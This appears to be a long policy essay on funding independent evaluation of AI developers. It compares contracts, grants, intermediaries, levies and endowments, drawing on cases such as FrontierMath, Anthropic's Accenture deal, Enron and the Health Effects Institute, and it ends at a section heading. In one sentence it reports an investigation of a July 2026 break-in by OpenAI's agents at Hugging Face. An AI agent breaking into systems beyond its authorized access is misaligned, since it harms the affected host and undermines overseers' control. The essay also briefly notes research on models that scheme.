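# How to Fund Research on AI Companies Without Making It Depend on Them

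## What it takes for research to be independent of the firms it studies

Research on an industry is independent when the firms in that industry do not control its questions, methods or conclusions. Such research is hard to arrange because those firms often have most of the money and nearly all of the inside knowledge. Drug companies pay for many trials of their own drugs, and listed companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. Governments, charities and universities have tried other arrangements in medicine, tobacco, air pollution and gambling, some for decades.

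The problem has quickly reached artificial intelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable AI models. In September 2026 their heads promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic has since given six researchers from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests such models, access close to an employee's, according to UA.News's *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI has signed up four outside organisations on narrower terms, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

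Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". For now it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for one team of evaluators, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR is funded by donations, which have grown fast. CNBC (2026) reported commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

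### Three meanings of "independent"

People who call a researcher independent may mean any of three things. Financial independence means the work would survive if someone who funds it, directly or through another body, withdrew. Autonomy means researchers choose their own questions and methods. Credibility means outsiders have reason to believe the result. The three often go together, but a researcher can have one and lack another.

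Transluce, a nonprofit lab that evaluates AI models, has considerable autonomy but less financial independence. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, with nothing from the companies themselves. These donations were unrestricted, and Transluce refuses any money that would give a funder editorial control or rule out a line of inquiry, so its staff choose what to study. But employees of two firms it studies supplied 38% of its income, and if they stopped giving, it would have to shrink or find other donors. An endowed institute that can test a model only on the developer's terms has the opposite problem, because its funding is secure but it has little autonomy.

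Credibility can fail even when the other two look sound. METR tells donors that it cannot accept gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence. Sacks points to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader version of the complaint. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether the public would trust the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. For him, independence depends on whether a reasonable outside observer would think the evaluator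 free of undue influence, and he finds support for that standard in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy.

That tests credibility well but the other two poorly. A chain of funding can give outsiders reason to doubt research even when no funder has influenced the findings. Outsiders can also trust research that a funder has shaped in undisclosed ways.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations called for all three kinds of independence in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. For autonomy, they wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control. They also wanted funding to continue after an unflattering result, and no payment to depend on the findings. For credibility, they wanted evaluators to disclose their conflicts of interest, methods and terms of access, and companies to redact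 reports only within narrow limits.

### Six control points

A payer can influence research only through a decision it makes or one the researcher expects it to make. Six such decisions, called control points, come up in most projects, roughly in this order.

1. Topic: which question to study. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave the research group Epoch AI $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres, according to Epoch AI's *Funders* page, and that money bought work on data centres and on nothing else.
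2. Researcher: who does the work. OpenAI reviews and approves the individual staff members whom Transluce sends to work inside the company, a condition that appears in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
3. Method: how, and for how long. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio narrowed its tests of OpenAI's Astra model and then had four business days for them, where the standard it follows treats at least 20 as often necessary, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.
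4. Publication: what the public gets to read. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's permission to publish, UA.News reported.
5. Renewal: whether the money continues. Pierre Azoulay and Wesley Greenblatt studied 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health in 2025 and found that projects with out-of-consensus approaches were less likely to win renewal, according to the Hindustan Times' *America's new era of private science*.
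6. Access: whether the researcher can see the thing under study. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models, and its free use of computing power, give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reported.

A payer who interferes with the topic, the method or the text usually leaves evidence, such as a contract clause, a short deadline or a deleted paragraph. The prospect of losing funding or access can influence a researcher even if the payer does nothing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?"

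Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who has a job offer from the company he is assessing, fears that he won't be invited back unless his report is glowing, and writes a favourable one. In his view, AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for third-party evaluations, cannot prevent the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluator's current work. This seems right, since a standard that governs one evaluation has little control over who is invited to do the next. But the example is hypothetical, so it illustrates an incentive without showing that any evaluator has acted on it. Evidence of that would be hard to collect, because it is difficult to tell whether an evaluator softened a sentence to please the company or out of caution.

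### The forms that money takes

How often a researcher must worry about renewal depends largely on the type of funding. Under a project contract, the payer buys a specified piece of work and sets the deliverables. With a project grant, the researcher proposes the project and the funder selects it, usually for one to five years. The US Department of Education's research arm, for instance, funds projects in three- to five-year cycles, according to Education Week's *The Future of Education Research* (2026). But the department has proposed a rule that would let it delay funding to projects "for convenience", so even that term is not firm.

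Core funding, also known as unrestricted or block funding, supports an organisation's general work rather than a specific project. A funder may give the same organisation both core and project funding. For example, Epoch AI lists $22.7 million of general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, alongside the grant for the data-centre tracker.

Lump-sum funding here means a single large payment that the recipient spends at its own discretion over several years. The European Union uses the same term in its research programmes for project grants that do not give researchers this discretion. Officials fix the size of these grants in advance and pay as researchers complete each work package, instead of reimbursing their actual costs.

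An endowment is capital that an organisation invests and keeps, using the returns to pay for its research. The share it spends each year is the payout rate. Endowments are expensive relative to the research they fund each year. At a payout rate of 4%, a research budget of $10 million a year needs $250 million of capital. If the organisation spent that capital directly, it could cover the same budget for 25 years even if the money earned nothing, but an endowment can fund the research indefinitely.

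The source of research funding and the form it takes are separate choices. A foundation can buy a narrow contract, and a studied firm could in principle endow an institute and never contact it again. The main funding designs each combine a source with a form, and they differ in who makes the decisions. Individual agreements depart from the usual pattern below, sometimes greatly.

| Design | Topic | Researcher | Method | Publication | Renewal | Access |
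|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project contract with the studied firm | Firm | Firm | Firm and researcher, in the contract | Firm, unless it signs the right away | Firm | Firm |
| Project grant | Researcher proposes, payer selects | Payer | Researcher, within the agreed plan | Researcher | Payer, every one to five years | Studied firm |
| Company money through an intermediary | Intermediary | Intermediary | Researcher | Researcher | Intermediary, while firms keep paying in | Studied firm |
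| Donations, with company money refused | Donor or researcher, depending on the form of the gift | Research organisation | Researcher | Researcher | Donors | Studied firm |
| Tax or levy | Public body | Public body | Researcher | Researcher | Public body, within limits that lawmakers set | Studied firm, unless a law compels it |
| Core funding | Research organisation | Research organisation | Research organisation | Research organisation | Payer, at the end of each term | Studied firm |
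| Lump-sum funding | Research organisation | Research organisation | Research organisation | Research organisation | Payer, once in several years | Studied firm |
| Endowment | Research organisation | Research organisation | Research organisation | Research organisation | No outside payer; trustees set the payout rate | Studied firm |

The funding designs differ most in how they handle renewal and hardly at all in access. A firm controls its unreleased products and internal records whether or not it pays the researchers, so changing the funder doesn't change that control.

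### Resource dependence

Organisation theorists use the term resource dependence for the idea that whoever supplies something you need has influence over you, and has more of it the larger their share of your supply and the harder they are to replace. A foundation that provides 40% of an institute's budget in a field with a dozen similar foundations may therefore have less influence over it than one that provides 20% in a field with no others. Savings also reduce a funder's influence, because an institute with two years' spending in the bank has two years to replace a funder who leaves. This is much of the reason for wanting lump sums and endowments.

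A long list of donors can make an organisation look safer than it is. The Anthropic employees who support Transluce may each decide separately, but if their wealth is largely in Anthropic shares, a fall in the company's value would hit all of them together, and the effect on Transluce would be much like losing one large donor.

Access and in-kind support (help other than money, such as free model use) create dependence in the same way. METR takes donations, and AI companies have given it access to their models and tokens, the units they use to measure model use. The developers may provide none of METR's cash income, but each is the only supplier of its own unreleased models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

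He may overstate it slightly. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide, and a developer that has publicly promised outside evaluation needs some of them to agree to its terms. SecureBio's four days with Astra suggest that this leverage has not gained evaluators much so far.

Resource dependence measures how much influence a payer could have, whether or not it uses that influence. A funder may provide an institute's whole budget and never interfere, while a minor payer may constantly pressure its researchers. Freedman worries about the pressure that builds up even when funders don't interfere. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who rely on the big developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

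### Five positions and what divides them

Some favour project contracts and grants, through which firms and funders buy research directly, because the money is available now and careful terms can protect the findings. Others would keep the companies' money but have an intermediary decide who gets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), for example, proposes a federal body that would use industry fees to finance accredited auditors and assign them to audits. METR and similar groups refuse company money and rely on a wide range of donors. Supporters of a tax or levy want the state to collect the money, so that firms have to pay and have no say in who receives it. Advocates of core funding and endowments care less about who pays than about giving researchers money that the payer cannot soon withdraw.

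Some of the disagreement is about values, but four of the disputed questions are at least partly factual. First, do funders change the findings, or mainly the questions that researchers ask? Contract terms can protect findings, but they can't get a question funded. Second, do longer and freer grants change what people choose to study, or do the same researchers carry on with the same work? The argument for core funding and endowments depends heavily on the answer. Third, are foundations and governments independent of AI developers, when some philanthropic fortunes include stakes in those companies and governments want the industry to grow? Fourth, can researchers be independent at all while the developer controls access? Even an endowed institute would then need the developer's consent to examine a model before its release.

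## The case for contracts and project grants

The best-known defence of buying research by contract is Victor Rothschild's *A Framework for Government Research and Development* (1971). Rothschild, a zoologist who had overseen research at Shell, wrote it while running the British cabinet's policy unit. He argued that government should buy applied research much as it buys anything else. Under what he called the customer–contractor principle, the customer "says what he wants", the contractor does it if he can, and the customer pays. He exempted basic research and proposed a surcharge of about 10% on contracts so that laboratories could pursue some questions of their own.

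He reasoned that even able scientists are badly placed to judge what a country most needs to know, and that a department that runs hospitals should choose the research questions because it has to act on the results. In 1972 the government adopted a scaled-down version of the plan and moved part of the budgets of the medical, agricultural and environmental research councils to the departments.

### What the buyer gets

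The argument also applies to a firm that needs to know how dangerous its own product is. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain it into a serious biological or cyber threat. Few outsiders have the equipment for that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and asked outside assessors to criticise the method over several weeks, as its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes. Their comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. Academics choosing their own topics would probably not have picked this job, and certainly would not have done it on the company's timetable.

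Contracts also let a payer move its money when the work is poor. A developer or ministry whose evaluator does careless work can hire another within months, whereas an endowed institute receives its income regardless of the quality of its work. If several evaluators compete, the better ones should win more business. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* recommends building a competitive market for AI evaluations, with accreditation so that buyers can recognise competent evaluators, public tools, clear guidelines and help connecting evaluators with AI companies.

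Project grants keep some of this discipline, because the funder still compares proposals and can decline to renew. But the researcher specifies the work and normally publishes without asking the funder's permission. A contract suits a funder that knows which test it needs, but a grant makes more sense when nobody yet knows what to measure, because there is no specification to put out to bid.

All of these advantages depend on a buyer who can recognise good work and wants it. Rothschild's departments often fell short at recognising it. In *Government and Research* (1983), Maurice Kogan and Mary Henkel followed the health department's attempt to act as a customer and found that officials struggled to turn policy worries into research questions without long conversations with the researchers. By then the department had returned its share of the medical research money to the Medical Research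 Council.

A frontier developer is a far better-informed customer than that, and it usually wants the truth about its own model, since an undetected flaw can do it serious harm. But it may not want the findings published. Rothschild never had to separate wanting the truth from wanting it published, because his customers were public bodies buying advice about hospitals or farms. When the customer is also the subject of the research, a contract is a good way to find flaws but a much weaker way to assure the public.

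### Paying for growth

Evaluators also need to grow, and customers can pay for that. CNBC reported that Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models perform industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. METR's fast-growing donations show that charity can pay for growth too, but donations don't necessarily rise with the number of models that need testing.

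Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue aims their developers didn't intend. It used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that houses other people's projects. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its work was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also thought that safety research needed to be much larger, and that frontier AI safety would become a big market it could help shape. It raised money from investors and set up a team to sell monitoring tools, starting with tools for AI coding agents. Philanthropy still pays for some of its research and its governance work.

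Taking investment gives a company more people to please. In response, Apollo reserves two board seats, the third and the sixth, for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks the developers hold all the bargaining power, took the first of these seats when the board had three, so he had one vote in three.

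Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also sets out conflict-of-interest rules. Apollo generally asks the companies it works for to pay fair market value, and it refuses pay that depends on the outcome. It takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation. These rules are sensible for a firm that sells only evaluations, but the published list does not mention product sales, and Apollo's product team is prioritising companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents. If a developer became a large buyer of its monitoring tools, a harsh evaluation could cost Apollo more than the evaluation fee.

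### A contract, clause by clause

Much of the case for contracts depends on the claim that good terms can protect the findings. Most research contracts cover the same few matters, and OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors that show how some of the terms are worded.

The scope clause sets the question, the methods and the time allowed. Researchers' independence is safest when the funder chooses the question and leaves the methods to them. OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. The time allowed matters just as much, because a four-day limit rules out some methods even if the contract doesn't mention them.

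The terms on deliverables set what the researcher hands over, when, and who then owns it. Protective terms tie payment to delivery and never to results, and OpenAI promises that no payment depends on results. In the excerpts from its contracts, assessors either keep the right to use their work for non-commercial research and teaching or get that right back as a licence.

Researchers most often run into trouble over confidentiality. In the excerpts from OpenAI's agreements with assessors, confidential information includes unreleased models and their outputs, the assessor's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. An assessor who signs such an agreement cannot publish findings, or the terms that restrict publication, without permission. Some excerpts are less strict. One ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts academic work on versions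 that OpenAI has released to the public. A researcher with enough bargaining power would ask for confidentiality to cover only what the company supplied, and for freedom to publish the contract.

Review before publication can mean a right to comment or a right to refuse. OpenAI's excerpt requires the company's written approval. The company says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause lists no grounds for refusal. A better clause sets a deadline, commonly 30 to 60 days, after which the researcher may publish even if the firm hasn't replied. OpenAI's November 2026 terms with Apollo moved in this direction by not allowing redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

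Termination clauses get the least attention, but a funder that can end the work at will can stop a study as soon as the early results look bad. To guard against this, the researcher needs payment for work already done, continued access to the data already collected, and a right to publish that continues after the contract ends.

The maker of the thyroid drug Synthroid paid Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper versions, and she found them equivalent. Her contract had an approval clause that barred publication without the company's written consent. In 1995, after the company objected, she withdrew a paper that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had already accepted. The journal published it in 1997.

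How often do institutions sign such clauses? Michelle Mello, Brian Clarridge and David Studdert put the question to the officials who negotiate drug-trial agreements at US medical schools, in *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (2005). They approached 122 schools and 107 took part. More than 85% of the officials said that their office would reject a clause letting the sponsor revise the manuscript or decide whether to publish the results. They were much more relaxed about other kinds of control:

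| Clause giving the sponsor power to | Would allow | Would refuse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the manuscript | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| Bar investigators from sharing data with others after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |
| Insert its own statistical analyses | 24% | 47% | 29% |

The 85% figure supports the case for contracts. By 2005, after scandals like Dong's, most medical schools had learned to refuse an outright veto. But a sponsor that writes the first draft has little need for a veto. About seven in ten officials also felt that competition for research money created pressure to compromise on contract wording. The survey measured what officials said they would accept, so actual contracts may have been worse, or better where a researcher insisted. Medical schools also have legal departments and many sponsors to choose from. An AI evaluator with 30 staff has only a handful of developers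 to negotiate with, and would probably get worse terms.

### FrontierMath

A contract that barred disclosure of its own existence caused the best-known funding controversy in AI evaluation. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, but it did not disclose that OpenAI had commissioned the work until 20 December. That day, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, where earlier models had scored about 2%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

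Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, conceded this was a mistake. The contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI held back to check for cheating. Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material.

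The commission produced a valuable benchmark. Academics and other developers came to use FrontierMath widely, and it is unclear who else would have paid that many mathematicians at the time. The money did not visibly soften Epoch AI's later judgement. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, well below OpenAI's headline figure. It noted that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal version, more computing power or a different set of problems. The secrecy caused the damage, and a sentence in the contract permitting disclosure would have prevented most of it.

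### The next contract

Contract wording like this governs the current job, but critics worry more about the next one. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie add that an assessor may come to rely on one AI company's regular contracts, own shares in it, or hope to work there.

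In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. In February 2001 Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and one of them wrote afterwards that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. They kept Enron, which filed for bankruptcy that December, and Andersen gave up auditing public companies the following year.

Defenders of paid evaluation usually reply that an evaluator won't ruin its reputation, its main asset, for one fee. Andersen is a difficult case for this view. Losing its reputation destroyed the firm, but that prospect did not stop the partners who dealt with Enron, perhaps because the fees were certain and exposure was not.

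An evaluator's dependence on a client is better measured by the share of income the client provides to the people who write the report than by the number of clients the evaluator has. Andersen had thousands of clients, and Enron accounted for less than 1% of its worldwide revenue. But it was a huge client for the Houston office that ran the audit, and the people there would have felt its loss directly. AI evaluators also have only a few frontier developers to sell to, so even a good evaluator can't have many such clients.

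Disclosure looks more promising, provided the evaluator can publish without the client's help. SecureBio has released its own reports on some of its pre-release assessments, separately from the developers' accounts. Readers can compare the two, which they couldn't have done with Enron. But disclosure doesn't show readers what the evaluator chose to leave out.

Refusing payment doesn't remove the fear altogether. METR took no money from OpenAI for its investigation of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, the AI model host. Yet METR and its partner, the nonprofit Redwood Research, made the rare admission that they had worried about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. This worry shaped judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting their report, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation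 carried by The Indian Express. They also said that they had left out nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. Defenders of contracts therefore have a fair point that payment is only part of the problem, though it may still add to it. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported differently once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

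### Accenture and the open letter

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture, announced on 18 September 2026, is the largest contract of this kind so far. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find flaws, checking whether they behave as intended and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity, and that figure probably covers much more than evaluation fees.

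Anthropic says it is paying directly because the work is important and urgent. It had already proposed pooled or government funding in a policy framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Paying directly is reasonable as a stopgap, because the models already exist and neither kind of funding does yet. But a stopgap that builds up a billion dollars of capacity around one payment model may be hard to replace, and Anthropic has set no date for replacing it.

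The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the same day, and more than 200 researchers had signed it by October. The signatories ask for protections when a developer pays an evaluator, not for evaluators to refuse the money, so a paid evaluator can meet their conditions. The table compares those conditions with what is known of the Accenture deal.

| The letter's condition | Accenture's position | Met? |
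|---|---|---|
| No frontier developer owns or governs the evaluator | Accenture is a separate listed company | Yes |
| No other significant commercial business with the developer | A joint business group and a large Claude deployment | No |
| No pay that depends on findings | Anthropic pays directly; nothing public links the money to results | Apparently |
| The evaluator keeps full editorial control | Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluator firms, The Indian Express reported | Doubtful |
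| Several evaluators, covering different risks | The deal is non-exclusive, and Anthropic promised more evaluators | In prospect |
| Openness about methods, findings and terms | Reporting arrangements were still undecided at the announcement | Unsettled |
| Funding that continues after unflattering findings | Anthropic decides whether to go on paying | No |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | "Comparable to an employee's" | Partly |

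The clearest failure is that Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a wider partnership in which the two companies set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Accenture is also the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Andersen was in much the same position, assessing a company with which it had a larger commercial relationship. Accenture earns money by installing Claude for its clients, so a damning report on Claude would hurt its own sales as well as Anthropic's.

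Accenture, a global consultancy, could survive losing the evaluation contract far more easily than METR or SecureBio could survive losing a main funder. It will also evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, which makes it less reliant on Anthropic's evaluation fees. But neither fact reduces the conflict of interest created by the December partnership, which is presumably worth more to Accenture than the evaluation work. The companies could reduce that conflict by keeping Faculty's evaluators away from the commercial business and not tying their pay to it, but the evaluators would still work for the same shareholders.

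Several of the letter's signatories run evaluation groups and stand to benefit from a ban on other commercial business, which would exclude the big consultancies that compete with them. Bak-Coleman's examples of staff moving between companies and evaluators include Page Hedley, who signed the letter as head of the standards group Guidelight and was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. The letter's minimum conditions cover ownership, business dealings and payment, but leave former employment to a general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts. That is a gap, but the condition that Accenture fails is still sensible.

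### When the law requires an audit

A developer that is legally required to undergo an audit cannot respond to a harsh evaluator by skipping the audit, but it can still look for a milder evaluator if the law lets it choose.

Illinois has done this with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From January 2028, it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission yearly audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act allows no financial interest between them except payment for the service, and that payment cannot depend on the results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Read strictly, the rule on financial interests would seem to exclude a firm in Accenture's position. Auditors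 must also receive the material they reasonably need. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* also helps evaluators in a smaller way, because a developer that gives a model to a third party mainly for evaluation has not "deployed" it.

California has focused more on deciding who may act as a verifier. Under SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the state attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers that volunteered for certification would gain a defence in some lawsuits. Each developer would choose its certifier from those bodies. The bill offered no public money for the reviews, so developers would presumably pay for them. CNBC reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, one creating a framework for verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors.

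The proposed FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July 2026, also relies on licensing. The government would license independent verification organisations to test whether developers meet safety criteria. CNBC reported that the policy nonprofit Fathom helped draft the bill. One argument for it, made in Fortune (2026), is that it would create a market in independent verification and so attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Unless the Act names other customers, the verifiers' customers will be the developers. The risk of losing its licence would give a verifier some reason not to be lenient with them. How much that helps depends on whether officials can spot leniency in a field with few agreed standards.

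After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 left companies paying their auditors, but it gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors and barred audit firms from selling many other services to the same client. None of the three AI measures goes as far in restricting who chooses the auditor. Miles Brundage, who runs the auditing nonprofit AVERI, has suggested going further, with a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", MINT Lab reported. AVERI had endorsed the Illinois bill, under which developers both select and pay their auditors. With a levy, developers would not pay their auditors directly either.

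## The case for company money handed out by an independent body

Firms can pay for research without selecting it, even where no law stops them from choosing their own auditors or researchers. They give the money to an intermediary, which decides by its own rules what to fund. Researchers apply and report to the intermediary and never negotiate with the firms.

The argument for making firms pay starts with responsibility. A carmaker profits from engines that foul other people's air, so it seems fair for the carmaker to pay for research into how much harm those engines do. Firms can also afford it, and a voluntary pool can start within months, whereas a tax has to pass a legislature first.

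The argument for an independent body is that it limits firms' control over the research they fund. The body chooses the topic and the researcher. A firm that pays into the pool has no agreement with the researcher, so it cannot restrict publication or offer a follow-up contract. Because several rival firms pay in, no single firm is the researcher's only source of funding.

Firms can also gain from this. When a company's own scientists report that its product is safe, few outsiders believe them. If the company gives up control, it may get an answer that regulators and courts will accept. This motive is weaker for a firm that expects bad news, and absent for one that benefits from lasting doubt, though such a firm might still want an intermediary that looked independent. Two American bodies, the Health Effects Institute (HEI) and the Council for Tobacco Research, took industry money and had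 boards of respected scientists, but they turned out very differently.

### How the Health Effects Institute works

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make vehicle manufacturers test whether their emissions harmed health. The manufacturers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were on bad terms, and each side produced studies to defend its position. Dan Greenbaum, then president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), called this "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022). The head of the EPA and the chief executives of the car companies negotiated an alternative, and HEI opened in 1980. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered fired.

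A study passes through HEI in these steps:

1. The EPA and the vehicle industry both pay for the core programme, in roughly equal parts when the arrangement works as intended.
2. A board of directors governs the institute. The EPA administrator and the core industry sponsors must both agree to the board, so in effect neither side can fill it with allies.
3. Every five years HEI consults the EPA, the companies, environmental groups and others, and writes a research plan.
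4. A research committee, which the board appoints without asking the sponsors, invites proposals on the plan's topics. Outside experts assess them, the committee selects the winners, and the board approves the selection after checking how the committee made it.
5. The research committee oversees the studies while they run.
6. A separate review committee examines each finished study. HEI has access to all the underlying data, and the reviewers write a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses.
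7. HEI publishes every final report with its commentary, whether or not the study found harm. The researchers may also publish in journals.

HEI has a second committee because people who chose a study and supervised it for years have some reason to want it to look good. HEI also takes no policy positions. Greenbaum explained that the board feared readers would take HEI's later findings as support for any policy it had argued for.

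The sponsors have some influence over topics because they are consulted on the five-year plan. They also agreed to HEI's remit when they set it up, which probably matters more. HEI studies how pollution affects health, and its job has never included checking whether a particular company's cars obey the law. In 2014 engineers at West Virginia University found that two Volkswagen diesel models emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the law allowed. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit funded mainly by foundations, had commissioned the work, and Volkswagen later admitted that it had installed software to cheat the official tests. Volkswagen's American arm is one of HEI's sponsors. HEI did nothing wrong here, but an intermediary that needs the firms' consent to exist is unlikely to start with a mandate to investigate them.

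### Forty-five years of results

GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed HEI early on in *Air Quality Standards* (1986). The EPA and 24 manufacturers were funding 49 HEI projects at an estimated cost of $15 million. Officials from both the EPA and the industry thought the institute's work was credible and objective. The government got $2 of research for each federal dollar, and the EPA considered at least 44% of the research highly relevant to current policy. The auditors suggested that the EPA and HEI discuss research topics more openly, and found no reason to stop the funding. However, HEI had completed only four of the 49 projects, and the officials who praised its work represented the bodies that paid for it.

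HEI faced a harder test in the 1990s. The EPA had based its 1997 limits on fine particles largely on two studies of death rates. One, by Harvard researchers, followed about 8,000 adults in six cities and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The other used a much larger group recruited by the American Cancer Society. Industry groups and some members of Congress disputed the findings and wanted the data, but the Harvard researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality. Both sides trusted HEI, which obtained the data and recruited a new team to audit them, repeat the analysis and try other statistical models.

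The new team confirmed the original findings in 2000, according to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025*. The result was unwelcome to the industries that had fought the limits, yet the vehicle makers kept funding HEI. This account is HEI's own, and confirming published work is easier than raising a new alarm. The result also suited the EPA, HEI's other main funder. When two funders want opposite results, a finding that one dislikes usually pleases the other, so the institute is less likely to lose both at once.

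That protection depends on both funders staying, and the EPA's contribution has become less reliable. These figures come from the Health Effects Institute's 2025 accounts and its *Annual Report 2020*.

| Year to June | EPA grants for the core programme | Industry contributions | EPA's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $5.8 million | $5.1 million | 53% |
| 2020 | $3.0 million | $5.3 million | 36% |
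| 2024 | $4.3 million | $5.3 million | 45% |
| 2025 | $2.2 million | $5.3 million | 30% |

Some of the swing is probably due to timing, since both low years came at the end of a five-year plan. But the EPA's grant has also shrunk. The agency awarded HEI $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to its *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute*, and in September 2025 it awarded $15 million for the five years to August 2030, according to HigherGov, a commercial database of federal awards. If the companies keep paying at the present rate, the EPA will supply a little over a third of HEI's core funding.

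The EPA still funds HEI's energy programme, which studies exposure to pollution from oil and gas production. Its contracts for the programme rose from $2.4 million to $5.1 million between 2024 and 2025. Including these contracts, the agency provided more than half of HEI's income in 2025. But the contracts pay for specified work, so they can't replace the core money. HEI runs the energy programme with its own research and review committees, so the sponsors don't select the studies there either.

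Even a grant that has been awarded can be cancelled. In 2025 the EPA cancelled 24 research grants at the University of California, saying they no longer fitted its priorities. In September 2026 it agreed to restore them permanently, about $19 million in all, in a settlement that still needs a judge's approval, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Wildfire and water research grants saved* (2026). One of the researchers who sued, Neeta Thakur of the University of California, San Francisco, served on HEI's research committee in 2025. HEI's founders designed it to withstand pressure from carmakers, but for now the government looks like a less dependable funder than the carmakers.

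### The Council for Tobacco Research

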